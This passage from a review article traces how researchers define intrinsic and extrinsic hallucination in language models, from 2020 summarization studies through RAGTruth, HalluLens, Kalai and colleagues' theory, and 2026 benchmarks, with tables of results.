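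The studies differed in other ways too. BART was pretrained on a large body of general text, but only one of the four systems in the 2020 study, BERTS2S, was. The 2020 study counted a summary as true only if all three annotators did, and Cao and colleagues describe no such requirement. Cao and colleagues also looked only at entities, while the 2020 annotators could mark any unsupported phrase, including an invented event. Since neither study separates these effects, the two figures can't show how much BART improved on the earlier systems.

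### Labels in current grounding benchmarks

Much of this research has moved to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and a large language model answers from them. These documents are the source, and researchers often call an answer "grounded" when the source supports it.

RAGTruth (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used dataset of 17,790 responses from six language models, in which annotators marked 14,289 hallucinated spans. They labeled each span as either a conflict with the source or "baseless information", and as either evident or subtle. Conflict and baseless information correspond to the survey definition's intrinsic and extrinsic types. In one example, the source reports that most of a group of injured people went to Kathmandu by road, and a model wrote that a team "airlifted" them. The annotators labeled this an evident conflict, although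 the airlift is not in the source and would arguably be extrinsic under the 2020 definition.

In RAGTruth, an addition counts as a hallucination even if it may be true. Niu and colleagues reasoned that language models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date, and that users of these systems usually want answers based only on the documents. They gave such spans an extra tag so that other researchers could treat them differently. The tag applies to 1,928 spans, or 13.5% of the total, and to about 29% of those in question answering. These percentages are not directly comparable with Cao and colleagues' figures, because the tag covers content that "may be truthful", whether or not anyone has confirmed it.

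*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but again redefined "extrinsic". Its annotators labeled a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supported it and a reader would accept it. They labeled other clear hallucinations "unwanted" and disputed cases "questionable". Only unwanted hallucinations could be intrinsic (contradicted by the passage) or extrinsic (neither supported by the passage nor factual), so a true addition such as "2016" cannot be extrinsic. Annotators agreed fairly well on which summaries were consistent and which were unwanted (0.75), but Bao and colleagues acknowledged low agreement on the benign and questionable labels.

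Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 mostly report a single verdict that does not separate contradictions from unsupported additions. Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, use language models as judges and count a whole response as inaccurate if one claim that needs support lacks it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) updated the judges and kept the same prompts. In *RankJudge* (2026), the judge marks each claim as grounded or not, and both contradictions and unsupported additions fail. The scoring process sometimes still distinguishes the two types. *MedRiskEval* (2025) used a judging prompt from the FACTS team that sorts sentences into supported, unsupported, contradictory and not needing support, but the FACTS leaderboard's published score does not distinguish unsupported sentences from contradictory ones.

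Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also rank models by classifying their outputs as either hallucinated or consistent. They tried adding "benign" as a third option for their automatic judge, which was given human-labeled summaries of the same article as examples. It correctly labeled only 10 of 84 benign summaries, labeling 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted. Separating harmless additions from harmful ones was therefore still difficult for a much newer kind of system than Cao and colleagues' detector, although the human labels used to evaluate it were unreliable.

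RAGTruth remains in use because its labels are unusually detailed. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public dataset of its kind with human labels fine enough to test detection word by word. Yet many studies don't distinguish between its four types of hallucination. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) merges all four into one label. The 2026 comparison of uncertainty measures does the same and calls everything in RAGTruth "intrinsic", including baseless information.

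Merging the labels can hide a serious weakness in a detector. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) presents a detector that found 75.8% of the evident baseless information in its RAGTruth tests but only 15.8% of the evident conflicts. In the question-answering part, conflicts made up about 7.5% of the hallucinated text, so missing most of them would barely lower a combined score. The paper suggests that baseless information is easier to detect because it often does not appear in the input, which makes its internal representation easy to tell apart from the source's. If so, the detector's success depends on whether the material came from the source, which is how the 2020 study divided hallucinations.

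## What the terms mean for large language models

A chatbot that answers a question from memory has no source document. If someone asks what Thomas Edison contributed to technology, the chatbot's only input is the question, which neither supports nor contradicts the claim that he improved the light bulb or the claim that he developed the first practical telephone. Both claims would be extrinsic under the 2020 definition and the survey definition, although the first is true and the second is false. Nearly every sentence a chatbot writes from memory would count as an extrinsic hallucination, so the label would no longer indicate a problem.

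Some researchers responded by dropping the two terms and checking such answers against real-world facts. Others kept the terms and checked the answers against the model's training data, the text it learned from.

### Replacing the pair

The telephone claim is an example from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), first posted in 2023. (Lei Huang is not the Huang who led the 2021 survey on summarization.) The group argued that the old categories suited systems built for one task, whereas large language models do many tasks, must follow users' instructions, and mostly hallucinate by getting facts wrong. They proposed two new categories. A factuality hallucination is output that conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. A faithfulness hallucination is output that departs from the user's input or contradicts itself.

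They divide factuality hallucinations into contradictions, such as the telephone claim, and fabrications. In their example of a fabrication, a model writes that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction, although there is no evidence that the animal existed. This is the survey definition's distinction between contradicted and unverifiable content, except that the output is checked against facts about the world instead of the source.

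In the three subtypes of faithfulness hallucination, the output conflicts with the user's instruction, the supplied text, or itself. In the first, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish correctly answers that the capital is Paris instead of translating the question. In the second, a model summarizing a passage that traces the Nile to the Great Lakes region of central Africa replaces that region with "mountain ranges". In the third, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3. This third subtype has no equivalent in the intrinsic-extrinsic distinction, because the conflict is between two parts of the output.

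The new scheme handles the Edison example well, but it has no obvious place for a true addition such as "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith. The date is not a factual error, and it is a faithfulness hallucination only if a "discrepancy" from the context includes additions as well as conflicts.

### Making the training data the reference

*HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, kept the old terms but revised the definitions used in the survey by Ji and colleagues. Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung co-wrote both papers. *HalluLens* defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is "not consistent with the *training data*" and that the input can neither support nor refute. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the input, either contradicting it or lacking support from it.

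That last clause makes a large class of errors intrinsic instead of extrinsic. An unsupported addition to a summary was the standard extrinsic hallucination in 2020 and stayed extrinsic under the survey definition, but it is intrinsic under the training-data definition. ANAH 2.0, one of the existing tests that *HalluLens* recommends for intrinsic hallucination, labels sentences as either contradicting the reference documents or unverifiable from them. Those labels match the survey definition's intrinsic and extrinsic types, but the training-data definition counts both as intrinsic.

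The new categories can also overlap, and the definitions alone do not settle which label applies when they do. If a summary gives a death toll that appears neither in the article nor in the training data, the figure is an intrinsic hallucination because the article does not support it, but it also meets both conditions for an extrinsic one.

The other major change concerns how hallucination relates to truth. In one example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games. But the answer agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* classifies it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination.

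A factually correct answer can also be an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the input. For example, a user might supply a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and ask where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris", the real location, has hallucinated intrinsically. FaithEval, another of the recommended tests, includes passages that contradict common knowledge, and models often answer from their training instead of from the passage.

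An extrinsic hallucination could also be true in principle, because a claim doesn't have to contradict the training data to count as one. One of the paper's examples is a description of "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist and is therefore absent from the data. By the same reasoning, a lucky guess about an event after the training data ends would be a true extrinsic hallucination.

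### The case against merging hallucination with factuality

*HalluLens* objects to Lei Huang's scheme because it treats factual errors as hallucinations. Judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about what that authority should be. Facts also change. TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, has an answer key stating that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. After the test came out, Thailand decriminalized cannabis for a time, so a model could have lost points for a correct answer during that period.

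The two problems also have different remedies. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is unsure, but it still doesn't know the answer. Giving it current documents can correct outdated knowledge, but it can still misread them. A developer could not tell from a single score for both problems which one to work on.

This argument is strongest for outdated knowledge, where the model has reproduced its training data correctly but the facts have since changed. It is weaker for claims that were never true. *HalluLens* does not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and a large collection of web pages will support many false statements. A model that repeats a medical myth from one of those pages has not hallucinated in this sense, even though it misinforms the user. Researchers would have to report factual errors separately, as the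 paper recommends, or a low hallucination rate could mislead users.

Extrinsic hallucination is also hard to identify in practice because developers rarely publish their full training data, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a statement appears in it. Access alone would not solve the problem, according to *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs* (Weng, 2024), a blog post that appeared before HalluLens. Weng distinguishes "in-context hallucination", where the output is inconsistent with source content in the prompt, from extrinsic hallucination, where the training data does not support the output. But the training data is so large that searching it for conflicts every time a model answers would be impractical. Weng therefore treats the data as a proxy for world knowledge and, in practice, checks whether the answer is true. The outdated Olympics answer fails that test, so Weng and HalluLens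 disagree about the case HalluLens uses to justify its definition, even though their definitions are nearly the same.

### Wikipedia and invented names as stand-ins

*HalluLens* also needed a substitute for the training data. It assumes that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, and it uses invented names that no training data should contain. Software generates new questions for its three tasks at each evaluation so that developers cannot train on a fixed set.

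PreciseWikiQA contains 5,000 short questions, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". The questions come from Wikipedia pages sampled at ten levels of difficulty, based on how central each page is in the network of links, which is a rough guide to how often its content appears in training data. A language model writes a question from one section of each page, then separately answers it from the same section. In a sample the team checked, 97.2% of these reference answers were correct. Another model judges whether the tested model declined to answer and, if not, whether its answer was right.

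LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for answers of at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. Software splits each response into claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. The team left out web search because it would check the claims against the latest facts rather than what the model could have learned.

NonExistentRefusal tests how models respond to questions about things that do not exist. Some names recombine parts of real species or medicine names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Others, such as Storyhouse, are names that language models invented for businesses, events and products, and the team ran web searches to confirm that the names were unused. A model fails if its response treats the thing as real.

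The team tested 13 models from 2024, all much less capable than those available in late 2026. The table gives results for six of them, in percent.

| Model | Short questions: declined | Short questions: wrong when answered | Short questions: correct overall | Long answers: claims supported | Invented names: accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |
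| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 86.4 |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers to the short questions, with about 53 right and 43 wrong out of every 100. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate when it answered, with about 32 right and 12 wrong, and it declined the rest. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Llama 3.1 8B declined so often that it got fewer than one question in ten right, which is why the benchmark reports refusals alongside errors.

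All 13 models accepted recombined species and medicine names more often than invented businesses, events and products. The rates for GPT-4o were 66% and 19%. The Claude models often hedged. One response described the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" as native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide.

These tasks only approximate the training-data definition. A model might give an answer that disagrees with Wikipedia but matches another page in its training data. Under the definition, that answer is not a hallucination, but PreciseWikiQA counts it as one. A model that describes an invented bookstore would also fail a factuality test, because the bookstore is missing from the world as well as from the training data. The team also found that PreciseWikiQA ranks models much as SimpleQA does, a factuality test with about 80% of its questions drawn from Wikipedia.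 Although the distinction between hallucination and factuality is clear in theory, it makes little difference to which models do better on these tasks. It matters more for questions about recent events, which HalluLens excludes.

### Hallucination as plausible falsehood

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues take a third position in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They define hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods" and cite Maynez and colleagues and Ji and colleagues for the two types. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's prompt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Extrinsic hallucinations "contradict the training data or external reality".

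This excludes the factual hallucinations of the 2020 paper, which were unsupported but true. The word "or" also combines the two references that HalluLens had tried to separate. The table shows how the three approaches would classify the same outputs, with some labels inferred from the definitions.

| Output | Factuality and faithfulness scheme | Training-data definition | "Plausible falsehood" definition |
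|---|---|---|---|
| "2016" in the Goldsmith summary | Faithfulness, if additions count | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination |
| Outdated answer about the Olympics | Factuality | Not a hallucination | Extrinsic |
| Common falsehood learned from the web | Factuality | Not a hallucination | Extrinsic |
| Description of the nonexistent Storyhouse | Factuality | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |

The main purpose of Kalai and colleagues was to explain why models produce falsehoods at all. They compare writing a valid statement with the simpler job of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second job if one treats every statement above a certain probability as valid. They then prove that, for a model fresh from its initial training,

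error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the misclassification rate is how often the model misjudges statements when half are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model never learned someone's birthday, it can do little better than chance at recognizing the right date, so its misclassification rate is close to one half and its error rate must be high. A related result gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

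The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors. No falsehood can then be grounded in the data, so, as Kalai and colleagues point out, the result also holds if hallucination is defined as output not grounded in the training data or prompt. Real training data does contain errors, and a falsehood that a model learns from it is grounded in the data. Such a falsehood is a hallucination only if the term is defined as false output.

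Later training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores better by guessing. Some newer tests penalize guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall launched in October, reports a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

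HalluLens instead calculates its hallucination rate as a share of attempted answers. On its short questions, the rate was 45% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 405B. Artificial Analysis's formula would give about 91% and 17% for the same results, because GPT-4o almost always guessed and Llama usually declined to answer. These figures are not comparable with those for the Gemini models, because the questions differ.

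### Usage in 2026

Papers from 2026 still use the two words in incompatible ways. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) define hallucinations as caused by "intrinsic (model-driven) or extrinsic (knowledge-driven) factors", and attribute this definition to Lei Huang's team. But Lei Huang's survey uses the two words to describe how an output relates to its source, and groups causes separately under data, training and inference. Maynez and colleagues had suggested a different cause for each type, but both causes were inside the model.

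Yang and colleagues classify the hallucinations of text models by factuality and faithfulness. For models that describe images, they use the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for subtypes of factuality hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misdescribes the image, while an extrinsic one describes it correctly but adds a claim about the world that is false or unverifiable. If the image is treated as the source, this is fairly close to the 2020 distinction, except that true additions no longer count as hallucinations.

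*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* credits the distinction to Ji and colleagues and adopts the definitions from HalluLens with one adjustment. It defines extrinsic hallucinations as those that lack support in knowledge the model is "expected to have encountered during pretraining". The word "expected" allows for the fact that nobody has checked the actual training data, and the paper calls the use of Wikipedia an approximation. It warns that comparing results across benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

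The study ranked its 46 uncertainty measures by how well they detected hallucinations in the three HalluLens tasks and in RAGTruth, its test of intrinsic hallucination. When the task changed but the model stayed the same, the rankings barely agreed, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.09 to 0.13 (0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings). When the model changed but the task stayed the same, tau was between 0.30 and 0.71. Within RAGTruth, the rankings were very similar for conflicts and for baseless information. For these measures, then, the task mattered more than whether an error contradicted its source. The averages do not show how much of the task effect comes from the type of hallucination, since the tasks also differ in other ways, such as answer length.

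In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) acknowledge that researchers use the terms differently, and they define the terms only for their own experiment. They call a hallucination intrinsic if the model misinterprets the prompt or source or reasons incorrectly from them, and extrinsic if the model adds something that a reader could not directly infer from the source. They cite both Maynez and colleagues and Ji and colleagues, but their definitions are closer to the 2020 version. An unsupported addition is therefore extrinsic in their paper but intrinsic in work that follows HalluLens.

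In Lee and colleagues' experiment, an editor model repeatedly rewrites a question to make a target model hallucinate, and a judge model scores the severity of each response. With Mistral 7B as both editor and target and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, 77.2% of the attempts to cause extrinsic hallucination and 74.2% of the attempts to cause intrinsic hallucination ended with a response in the most severe category. The researchers also asked crowd workers to compare pairs of responses. The majority agreed with the judge model's ordering for 85% of the extrinsic pairs and all of the intrinsic ones.

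That seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that crowd workers agreed much less about intrinsic errors than about extrinsic ones. But Lee and colleagues gave their workers the easier task of saying which of two responses was more logically inconsistent, whereas workers in the earlier study had to decide whether a single summary contained an intrinsic error. Agreement among the workers in Lee and colleagues' study was 0.64 for both types.
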